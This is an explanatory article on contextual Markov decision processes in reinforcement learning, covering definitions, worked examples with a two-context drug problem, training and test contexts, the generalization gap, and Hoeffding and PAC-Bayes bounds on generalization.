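# Contextual Markov decision processes as a model of generalization in reinforcement learning

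## Markov decision processes and the problem of training on one task

A contextual Markov decision process, or contextual MDP, is a mathematical model of a family of related decision problems, such as playing the levels of a video game or treating the patients of a clinic. A variable called the context specifies one of these problems at the start of each episode and stays the same until the episode ends. The model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers use it to ask whether a program trained on some of the problems will do well on the others, a question that the field's standard experiments long left out.

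A contextual Markov decision process extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a single decision problem. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the MDP to Bellman (1957) and the partially observable MDP to Åström (1965).

### States, actions and return

An MDP has two sides. The agent makes the decisions. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which for a robot includes its own motors. At each time step the agent sees the current state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a next state. In the notation of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, five things specify the whole process:

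- $S$, the set of states;
- $A$, the set of actions;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition probability, which is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- $R(s, a, s')$, the reward for that transition, always a single number;
- $p(s_0)$, the probability of starting in state $s_0$.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when its charge is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but runs down the battery. A search that begins on a low charge leaves the charge low with probability $\beta$. With probability $1-\beta$ the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. A probability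 and an expected reward for every combination of state, action and next state fully specify the environment.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that still matters for the future. If the robot's battery also wore out with age, a state of "high" or "low" charge would no longer be enough, and the designer would have to add the battery's age. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple way to meet the requirement is to use the entire history so far as the state. This always works, but the resulting set of states may be too large to use.

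A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting, a probability for each action in each state. An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets and the next episode begins regardless of how the last one went. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in it, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return:

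$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right], \qquad s_0 \sim p,\quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The expectation averages over the luck of the starting state, the policy's own randomness and the luck of the transitions.

Many papers replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so Gazi and colleagues interpret $1/(1-\gamma)$ as an effective horizon. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

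If the agent already has $T$ and $R$, it can compute the best policy, which is called planning. The computation works backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. With two steps left, the best action maximizes the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the last step, and so on back to the start. The best action can therefore depend on the time left as well as on the state. For example, a can-collecting robot with one step left gains nothing by recharging. But the agent does not need to remember how it reached its current state. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without $T$ and $R$ and has to learn how to act from experience.

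### When the agent sees only part of the state

Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds to the MDP a set $O$ of observations and an observation function $\phi$, which maps the state to what the agent sees, possibly with noise. The policy must then choose actions based on observations.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot navigating an office building in which many corridor junctions look alike. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation will do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, so it fails when the goal is to the left of one and to the right of another. The robot needs to remember where it has been. A good policy in a POMDP therefore generally takes as input all past observations, actions and rewards in the episode. A probability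 distribution over the possible states, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a belief state, can replace that history without any loss.

In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, each arrangement equally likely. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the prize and −100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random gives an average reward of $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$, so listening is better. Over a long run, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent needs memory to keep this running count, and it needs more memory when its hearing is less accurate. At 65% accuracy, it has to wait for a margin of five.

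In the tiger problem, the tiger's location is chosen at random at the start and does not change while the agent listens. The agent cannot observe this location, which determines the value of every action. A hidden context has the same properties.

### Contextual bandits

The contextual bandit is a different simplification, in which the agent sees everything relevant but each episode consists of one action. Gazi and colleagues define it as an MDP with $H = 1$. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and researchers still call the actions arms.

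Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to the Yahoo front page. In each round:

1. A visitor arrives, and the algorithm sees a list of numerical features that describe the visitor and each available article. These features are the context.
2. The algorithm picks one article to show.
3. The payoff is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm updates its rule for picking articles.

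The algorithm gets no feedback on whether the visitor would have clicked on another article, so it has to try articles that look worse to learn about them. On a log of over 33 million events from the site, Li and colleagues' method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also gives user profiles of this kind as the main motivation for the model. In this model, actions do not affect later contexts, so the article that one visitor gets has no influence on who arrives next. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, borrowed the word "context" from this literature for problems in which actions do affect what happens next. In their main example, a visitor stays for several pages, and the site has to infer from the clicks what sort of person the visitor is. They also mention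 diabetes patients, whose sugar levels rise and fall in a pattern that depends heavily on age and gender. A contextual MDP separates variables that stay fixed over the course of the measurements, such as age and gender, from those that change, such as the sugar level.

### Training and testing on the same process

Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, has a routine check for generalization. The researcher splits the examples into non-overlapping training and test sets, fits the predictor on the training set and measures its error on the test set. Usually both sets come from the same distribution. A predictor that has only memorized its examples will have low error on the training set but high error on the test set.

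Classical reinforcement learning has no such split. The researcher trains an agent in one MDP and reports its return in that same MDP. The formula for $J(\pi)$ contains one $T$, one $R$ and one $p$, so every policy has the same expected return in training and in testing. A policy that has memorized one level can therefore score as well as a policy that can play the game. The formula also doesn't cover a new level, a robot with a heavier arm or the next patient, because each has its own transition probabilities and is therefore another MDP. Making the level part of the starting state combines all the levels into a single large MDP, but training on some levels and testing on others then requires one $p$ for training and a different $p$ for testing. These define two MDPs, and the definition of an MDP doesn't specify how they are related.

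A weaker kind of generalization fits inside one MDP. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes the within-task case, where the test episodes come from the same simulator as the training episodes but use different random seeds, from the out-of-task case, where the simulator's settings change. In the within-task case, the agent meets new states and random outcomes, but the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. This is worth testing, but it usually isn't the concern when people put a trained policy on a real robot.

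In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote that the most common benchmarks still encouraged researchers to train and test on the same environments, and that agents which had mastered ten levels of a game often failed badly on the eleventh. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates each level from a numerical seed, to measure this effect. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an effectively unlimited supply, and tested all of them on unseen levels with no further training. With their basic network, agents overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels and still overfitted somewhat at 16,000, which scores on the training levels alone would not have shown.

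Scoring agents on the game they trained on has also hidden what they learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained on single Atari games and tested them on variations of those games, most of them easier than the original. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. One variation freezes that paddle whenever the ball travels towards the agent, which would hardly affect a human player. Across 15 games with one variation each, IMPALA, the strongest standard agent, lost more than half of its performance on 10, and the other standard agents did worse. Human volunteers, who had practised each original game for 10 to 15 minutes, did better on the variation than on the original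 in 13 of the 15 games.

The title is broader than this experiment supports. Each agent had trained on one version of one game, while the volunteers had a lifetime of other experience, and IMPALA's average score on a wider set of variations stayed above that of expert humans. The narrower conclusion still seems solid. Watching the opponent's paddle is a good policy for the one process in which the agents trained, and no score in that process can distinguish it from watching the ball.

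The same problem occurs outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller for a communication network may fail on a new network layout if it has trained on only one. It recommends that researchers hold out not just random seeds for the final test but also whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of high load. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for making the characteristics that vary between environments an explicit part of training.

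Some applications need only a single process. Gazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation and then raced with a fixed policy, which could work because the physics, controls and scoring changed little between training and deployment. They contrast this with health apps that decide when to prompt a patient. Patients differ from one another, and they may delete the app if the prompts annoy them.

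### An example with two contexts

A very small family of decision problems is enough to show most of what changes once there is more than one process. It has two contexts. At the start of each episode a fair coin picks one of them, and that context holds for all $H$ steps. There is only one state, so actions affect nothing but the reward. At every step the agent chooses among three actions, L, R and S, with these rewards:

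| Action | Reward per step in context 1 | Reward per step in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For example, two types of patient might look the same on arrival. Drugs L and R each cure one type and do nothing for the other, and an older drug, S, helps both types moderately.

Fixing the context leaves an ordinary, trivial MDP. The example has two versions that differ only in what the agent sees. In the observed version, the agent sees the context before its first action. In the hidden version, it is given the table and the odds of the coin, but sees only its own actions and the reward after each one.

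## The definition and its two versions

The three-drug example is a complete contextual MDP, which researchers would write in one of two ways. One version keeps the context outside the state and assigns a separate MDP to each context. The other makes the context a fixed part of the state. Both describe the same family of problems but differ in how much they specify about where contexts come from and what the agent sees.

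### The 2015 definition

Hallak and colleagues defined a contextual MDP as a tuple

$$(C, S, A, M(c)).$$

$C$ is the context space, meaning the set of possible contexts. $S$ and $A$ are the states and actions. $M$ is a function that maps each context $c$ to an MDP,

$$M(c) = \big(S,\, A,\, p^c(y \mid x, a),\, r^c(x),\, \pi_0^c\big),$$

where $p^c(y \mid x,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to state $y$ after action $a$, $r^c$ is the reward and $\pi_0^c$ is the distribution of starting states. The superscript marks what may differ between contexts. All contexts share $S$ and $A$, and the definition puts no other restriction on how the MDPs relate to one another.

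In the paper's main example, a website infers a visitor's type from clicks, and that type is the context. Sites usually recognize returning visitors by cookies, but this fails when a visitor is new or when several people share a device, as when a child uses a parent's tablet. The site then has to infer the type while choosing what to show.

The paper says little about contexts that the agent can see. If there are $K$ of them, the agent can simply learn $K$ separate models. The problem is harder when the contexts are visitor profiles on a website and their number grows with the number of visitors, because the site then has to group similar profiles. The paper leaves this case aside too. The rest of it is about a small, known number of hidden contexts, and it assumes that only the transition probabilities differ between contexts, while the rewards and starting states stay the same.

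Hallak and colleagues deliberately assumed no probability distribution over contexts. The environment picks one at the start of each episode "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". This makes the model more general, but a policy then has a separate expected return for each context, and the definition gives no way to combine them into a single score. They instead compared their agent with an all-knowing one that follows the best policy for the correct context from the first step. An agent that has to work out the context loses some reward in every episode relative to this standard, so its total loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however much it has learned. They acknowledged that the standard is awkward and left a better one to future work.

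### The version with the context in the state

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) defines a contextual MDP as a single MDP whose state has two parts, $s_t = (c, s'_t)$. The context $c$ stays constant throughout an episode, while $s'_t$ may change. In one of the paper's experiments, the context is a picture of an item of clothing. The agent guesses what the picture shows, receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing at the same picture until it answers correctly. An episode can therefore last several steps, so this is not a contextual bandit.

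Kirk and colleagues built on this definition and wrote the contextual MDP as a POMDP:

$$\mathcal{M} = \big(S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c)\big).$$

$S'$ is the set of underlying states, which can change during an episode. The full state is a pair $(s', c)$. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a context from the context distribution $p(c)$ and then a starting state from $p(s' \mid c)$. The observation function $\phi$ maps the pair to what the agent sees. One condition separates a contextual MDP from other POMDPs:

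$$T\big((s'_{t+1}, c') \mid (s'_t, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c.$$

In words, no action can change the context. Setting $p(c) = 1$ for a single context gives one context-MDP.

The context counts as observed if $\phi(s', c) = (\phi'(s'), c)$, meaning the agent receives $c$ itself along with whatever it sees of the underlying state. The agent may still not face an MDP, because $\phi'$ can hide part of that state. For example, a robot that knows the friction of its floor exactly but has a dirty camera has an observed context and a partly hidden state. A context is hidden by the formal definition even if $\phi$ passes on part of it. Kirk and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the patient determines the context. A doctor can read the patient's history but can't see in advance how the patient will respond to a drug.

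The observation function also allows contexts that change only how things look. In the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the context sets the colours of objects and the angle of the camera. The 2015 tuple has no observation function, so covering this case would require treating the camera images as states.

### The two-context example in both forms

In the 2015 form, the example has contexts $C = \{1, 2\}$, a single state $x$, and the drugs L, R and S as actions. $M(1)$ is the MDP in which L gives a reward of 1, R gives 0 and S gives 0.6. $M(2)$ is the same, but with the rewards for L and R swapped.

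This doesn't quite fit the original notation, in which the reward $r^c(x)$ depends only on the state. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) solves the problem by keeping the same tuple but letting the reward depend on the action too. We can also solve it by adding a state for each outcome, with reward 1 for "cured", 0 for "not cured" and 0.6 for "partly better". Drug L then leads to "cured" in context 1 and to "not cured" in context 2. The rewards are the same in both contexts and only the transitions differ, so the 2015 paper's assumption of shared rewards is less restrictive than it seems.

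Either way, the tuple includes neither the coin nor whether the agent sees how it landed, so the observed and hidden versions of the example have the same description under the 2015 definition.

In Kirk and colleagues' form, the states are $(x, 1)$ and $(x, 2)$, and each leads back to itself whatever the agent does. The distribution $p(1) = p(2) = 1/2$ represents the coin. The two versions differ only in $\phi$, with $\phi(x, c) = (x, c)$ in the observed version and $\phi(x, c) = x$ in the hidden version.

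The context distribution lets us rank policies by a single number. The table gives the return over $H$ steps for a few simple policies.

| Policy | Context 1 | Context 2 | Average with a fair coin | Average if context 1 has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | $H$ | 0 | $0.5H$ | $0.8H$ |
| Always R | 0 | $H$ | $0.5H$ | $0.2H$ |
| Always S | $0.6H$ | $0.6H$ | $0.6H$ | $0.6H$ |
| L in context 1, R in context 2 | $H$ | $H$ | $H$ | $H$ |

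Whether "always L" is better than "always S" depends on the coin's odds. "Always S" is better with a fair coin, and "always L" is better if the coin favours context 1 strongly enough. The policy in the last row, which needs to see the context, is the best at any odds. So the context distribution affects which policy is best when the context is hidden, but not when the agent sees the context and can choose its actions separately for each one.

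### Whether the context belongs in the state

Hallak and colleagues considered putting the context in the state but rejected the idea. They argued that a context never changes within an episode, so the combined process splits into unconnected chains of states. They thought this wasted space and reduced the model's ability to generalize.

Keeping a separate transition table for each context saves space. One of their simulations had 100 states and 20 contexts. Combining them gives 2,000 states, so a full table of transition probabilities for one action has 4 million entries. Twenty separate tables have 200,000 entries in total. The other 95% of the large table consists of transitions between contexts, which all have probability zero.

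The point about generalization is weaker, because separate tables don't carry anything over between contexts either. With 20 observed contexts, they suggest learning 20 separate models. In both forms, experience in one context helps in another only under a further assumption about how the contexts resemble each other.

For observed contexts, Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, proved that the two forms are equivalent. They study programs that learn to adjust another algorithm's settings while it runs, and each problem the algorithm has to solve is a context. Their proof covers episodes of limited length with deterministic transitions. It builds a single MDP whose states are the pairs $(s, c)$ and compares the best achievable return from $(s, c)$ with the best achievable return from $s$ in $M(c)$:

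1. When the episode is over, both are zero.
2. Suppose the two are equal whenever at most $n-1$ steps remain. With $n$ steps left, each action gives the same immediate reward in both processes and leads to the same next state, with $c$ unchanged. The returns from that next state are equal by assumption, so the best action and its return are the same too.

In the reverse direction, any MDP is a contextual MDP with one context.

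Adriaensen and colleagues still prefer to keep the context separate, for practical reasons. An agent that knows which problem it is working on can tell whether a low reward came from a poor policy or a hard problem, and can choose to practise on the harder problems. Modi and colleagues add that planning for one patient requires computation only over $S$, while planning in the combined MDP covers every pair of state and context. These advantages depend on the algorithm, since one that recognizes the context inside the state can gain them too.

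Hallak and colleagues accepted that a POMDP can represent their model but considered POMDPs too general, since a hidden state can usually change at every step. Requiring that $T$ never change $c$ largely resolves this objection. Kirk and colleagues' version seems more useful for studying generalization, because a policy's performance across contexts depends on how often each context occurs and on what the agent sees. Hallak and colleagues' 2015 version is more natural when there is no distribution over contexts. For example, Modi and colleagues prove guarantees that hold even if an adversary picks the sequence of contexts.

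### When a random seed counts as a context

Computers simulate chance with a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Fixing the seed fixes every chance event in the simulation. For the can-collecting robot, seed 17 might mean that in every run the second search on a low charge drains the battery and the third does not. If the state includes the step count, then the current state, the action and the seed determine the next state.

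The seed meets the formal requirements for a context because it stays fixed for the episode and determines the transitions. On this reading, any random simulator of a single task is a contextual MDP with one deterministic context-MDP per seed.

Kirk and colleagues noticed this and ruled it out. They assume that the random seed is set by chance and do not model it as a context, on the grounds that nobody can control such randomness in the real world.

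Without such a rule, a test with new random seeds in an unchanged simulator would count as a test in new contexts. Agents would also be measured against an unattainable standard. In a game where the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a coin flip, every policy earns 0.5 on average. If the seed is the context, the best policy for each context earns 1, so every agent would seem to fall short by 0.5 on average, no matter how much it trained.

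Control alone can't separate a context from noise. Kirk and colleagues treat a clinic's patient as a context, even though the clinic doesn't control which patients fall ill. They also treat some seeds as contexts. In Procgen, a suite of video games that generate their own levels, a seed determines the level, and each game is a contextual MDP.

A better test may be whether the variable has lasting effects that an agent could detect early in an episode and use later. In the two-context example with $H = 1$, the hidden version is indistinguishable from an ordinary MDP in which L gives a reward of 1 half the time. With $H = 2$, an agent that chooses L first can infer from the reward what L will give at the second step, which it couldn't do if the environment flipped a new coin each time. A level's layout and a patient's response to a drug also have lasting effects, but an agent can't use the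 outputs of a good random number generator to predict later ones.

### Earlier names and current use

The idea is older than the 2015 definition. Hallak and colleagues cite 2013 work by Kiseleva and colleagues that applied contextual MDPs to types of web users. In the same year, Brunskill and Li analysed agents that face a small, finite set of MDPs without seeing which one they are in. They called this multi-task reinforcement learning, and Modi and colleagues regard it as a case of the contextual MDP. Closely related models with finitely many MDPs are called hidden-model MDPs, multi-model MDPs and concurrent MDPs. In the hidden-parameter MDP, from 2016, hidden numbers govern the dynamics.

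Two similar terms have different meanings from "contextual MDP". In multiple model-based reinforcement learning, an agent blends several models within one episode, whereas a contextual MDP has exactly one correct model per episode. In concurrent reinforcement learning, an agent handles many interactions at once, such as visits to a website. Each visitor may have a different hidden context, but "concurrent" refers to the timing of the interactions, not to the family of MDPs.

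The contextual MDP now appears to be the usual model for research on zero-shot transfer, in which researchers test a policy on new contexts without further training. *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that most work in this area uses the model, but it says so in a review of related work and does not base the claim on a count of papers.

Recent papers tend to combine the two versions. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) lists the context space separately from the states, as in the 2015 form, but adds a context distribution. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* also draws contexts from a distribution. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the 2015 family of MDPs with no distribution in the tuple, and follows Kirk and colleagues in dividing contexts into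 training and test contexts.

The fullest combination is in *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for penetration testing, the authorized practice of attacking a computer network to find its weaknesses. Each context is a network with its own machines, connections and vulnerable software. The context is not part of the agent's observations, so the agent has to discover these details by scanning. *NASimJax* calls its model a contextual POMDP. The model gives each context its own transitions, rewards, observation function and starting distribution, as in a family of MDPs, and adds a distribution over contexts, $p(c)$. The objective is the expected return averaged over $p(c)$.

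Not all research on new tasks uses contextual MDPs. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), an agent learns from recorded transitions without rewards. It then receives a small set of states with their rewards and has to produce a good policy for that reward function without updating what it learned before. The paper formulates the problem in an ordinary MDP, with a single set of transition probabilities and a reward function that is specified later, although each reward function could be treated as a context.

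## Training contexts, test contexts and the generalization gap

A contextual MDP describes a whole family of problems, but an experiment trains an agent on only some of them. Kirk and colleagues express this by restricting the model to a subset of contexts. For a subset $C' \subseteq C$, the restricted model $\mathcal{M}|_{C'}$ keeps the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, but only contexts in $C'$ can occur, with probabilities

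$$p'(c) = \frac{p(c)}{Z} \ \text{ if } c \in C', \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{c \in C'} p(c).$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one again. For example, if three types of patient have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a trial enrols only the first two, their probabilities become 0.625 and 0.375. The formula assumes discrete contexts. If the context is a continuous quantity such as mass, any finite set of values has probability zero, so $Z$ is zero and the division is undefined. Researchers can instead give each sampled context equal weight, as *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* does.

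The expected return of a policy in a contextual MDP is its average over contexts,

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the policy's expected return in the context-MDP for $c$.

In a zero-shot policy transfer problem, the researcher picks a contextual MDP, a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent interacts with $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$ for a fixed number of steps or episodes and then produces a policy. The goal is to maximize that policy's return on the test contexts, $\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$, with no further training. The policy may take the history of the current episode as input, so a robot can work out how heavy a box is by pushing it, but the policy carries nothing over to the next episode.

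The generalization gap is the difference between the two returns:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

Suppose we train on context 1 of the three-drug example and test on context 2.

| Policy | Training return (context 1) | Test return (context 2) | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | $H$ | 0 | $H$ |
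| Always S | $0.6H$ | $0.6H$ | 0 |
| A random drug at each step | $0.53H$ | $0.53H$ | 0 |
| Always R | 0 | $H$ | $-H$ |

Training leads to the policy "always L", which has the largest generalization gap and the lowest test return. However long the agent trains in context 1, it cannot learn that L fails in context 2.

### Test contexts inside and outside the training distribution

For example, a robot might push boxes across a floor, with the mass of the box as the context. During training, the masses are drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 kg. Test masses are in-distribution if they are new draws from the same distribution, as supervised learning usually assumes, and out-of-distribution if they come from any other distribution.

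A test is interpolation if its context values lie within the training range and extrapolation if they lie outside it. A test at 1.5 kg is interpolation even if the robot never trained on a box of exactly that mass, and a test at 3 kg is extrapolation. The test distribution can also shift without extrapolation, as when every test box weighs between 1.9 and 2 kg, which is still within the training range. Papers often treat extrapolation and out-of-distribution testing as the same thing. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks*, for example, uses 20 training contexts, 20 "in-distribution (interpolation)" contexts and 20 "out-of-distribution (extrapolation)" contexts, with no overlap.

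Adding a second variable, such as floor friction, creates an intermediate case that Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. Suppose training covers every mass on slippery floors but only the lightest boxes on rougher floors. A medium-weight box on a slightly rough floor is then a new combination of familiar values. These distinctions don't apply when the context is a random seed. Seed 18 is no more similar to seed 17 than to seed 90,000, so a new seed can only be another draw from the same generator.

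Kirk and colleagues' definition restricts a single distribution to two subsets, so it can't describe tests that use the same box masses in different proportions. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, use separate distributions $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{eval}}$. In their study of domain randomization, which means training on contexts drawn at random from a simulator, they kept a shifted set of test contexts fixed while widening the training range over five levels. The test contexts lay outside the two narrowest ranges, partly outside the middle one and inside the two widest. Whether a context is out-of-distribution therefore depends on the training distribution. For example, a 3 kg box requires extrapolation after training on 1 to 2 kg, but not after training on 0.5 to 5 kg.

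### A context as a data point

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) made the analogy with supervised learning exact. An environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp, takes the place of an input. The policy takes the place of the predictor, because it determines what the robot does in each environment, and the cost of the resulting run takes the place of the prediction error. The sample size is then the number of independent contexts, so running more episodes in the same context does not increase it.

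Agents can also memorize their training levels. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) treat a training level as a fixed function from sequences of actions to outcomes, so the same moves always have the same result. In effect, the random seed becomes part of the context. An agent can recognize a level by its background, or because it is the only training level with two enemies before the first platform, and then replay the best moves for that level. Bertran and colleagues prove that the best policy for a finite set of levels can do worse on new levels than a policy that ignores which level it is in, even if it does better in training. A generalization gap can therefore appear even when the training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

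The analogy with supervised learning is weaker for evaluation. One labelled example is enough to compute any predictor's error on that input, but a reinforcement learning policy usually has to be run in a context to find its return there, because a different policy would have visited different states.

### How much 200 training contexts can guarantee

The analogy lets us bound the gap with Hoeffding's inequality. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be independent draws from $p(c)$, and choose a policy $\pi$ before seeing them. Let $X_i$ be the policy's expected return in context $c_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The training return is the average $\bar{X}$, and the return over the whole distribution is $\mu = \mathbb{E}[X_i]$.

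1. For any $s > 0$, Markov's inequality and the independence of the contexts give
$$P(\bar{X} - \mu \geq \varepsilon) \leq e^{-sn\varepsilon} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_i - \mu)}\big].$$
2. Each $X_i$ lies in an interval of length 1, and Hoeffding's lemma says that each factor in the product is then at most $e^{s^2/8}$.
3. The right-hand side is therefore at most $e^{-sn\varepsilon + ns^2/8}$. This is smallest at $s = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

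The same argument covers errors in the other direction, so

$$P\big(|\bar{X} - \mu| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 200 contexts and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), $\varepsilon$ is about 0.10.

But training picks the policy after seeing the contexts, and the policy it picks may be one that got lucky on them. To allow for this, suppose the agent chooses from $K$ policies listed in advance. The chance that the training return misleads us about at least one of them is at most $K$ times the chance for a single policy, so

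$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million policies and 200 contexts, the error $\varepsilon$ is about 0.21. Increasing the number of policies $K$ from one to a million only roughly doubles the error, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm.

A neural network defines a much larger class of policies. With a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, it can represent up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ policies. With 200 contexts the formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 235$, which is useless for returns between 0 and 1. Getting $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training contexts. The network may still generalize well, because the bound is only an upper limit that has to cover every policy the network could represent, including ones that training would never find.

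The bound relies on two other assumptions. The first is that we know the exact return in each training context, though in practice we estimate it from a few episodes. This matters little if we run fresh episodes with a fixed policy, because the averages are still independent across contexts and have the right mean. Returns logged during training are less suitable, because the policy was changing while the agent collected them. The second assumption is that test contexts come from the same distribution as the training contexts, so the bound does not apply to a 3 kg box if the training distribution only includes boxes up to 2 kg.

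Testing on held-out contexts avoids the problem with large networks. After training, the network is a single fixed policy, so 200 new contexts are enough to estimate its return to within about 0.10, however many parameters it has. If researchers also use those contexts to pick the best of 100 networks, the error rises to about 0.14. It therefore makes sense to choose between networks using a third set, the validation contexts. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao et al., 2026) uses validation contexts to adjust the reward function the agent trains on, and then tests on other contexts.

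### Tighter bounds

Majumdar and colleagues replace the count of policies with a measure of how far training moved from a starting guess. They fix a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies in advance, and training produces another distribution, $P$, from which the robot draws its policy. With costs between 0 and 1, the expected cost in new environments is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

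$$\text{training cost} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{D}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If $P_0$ is uniform over $K$ policies and $P$ puts all its weight on one, the divergence is $\ln K$, which is close to the earlier bound. It is smaller if $P$ stays spread out.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle that steers around obstacles using one of 50 simple rules. With 100 training environments and 99% confidence, a slightly tighter version of the formula guaranteed a collision rate of at most 17.8%, and the true rate was about 8.7%. The Hoeffding bound for 50 policies would add more than 20 percentage points to the training collision rate, so its guarantee would have been weaker. With 10,000 environments, the guarantee was 9.6% and the true rate 8.3%. They also guaranteed a success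 rate of at least 70.6% for a neural network that grasps new objects, after training on 2,000 objects. Useful guarantees are therefore possible for neural networks, although training here adjusted only the last three layers and took the rest from an existing image-recognition network.

Majumdar and colleagues also extended the bound to shifted test distributions, provided that their divergence from the training distribution stays below a stated limit. The extended bound can help if heavy boxes become more common. It doesn't help with extrapolation, because the divergence is infinite if the test distribution includes masses that could never occur in training.

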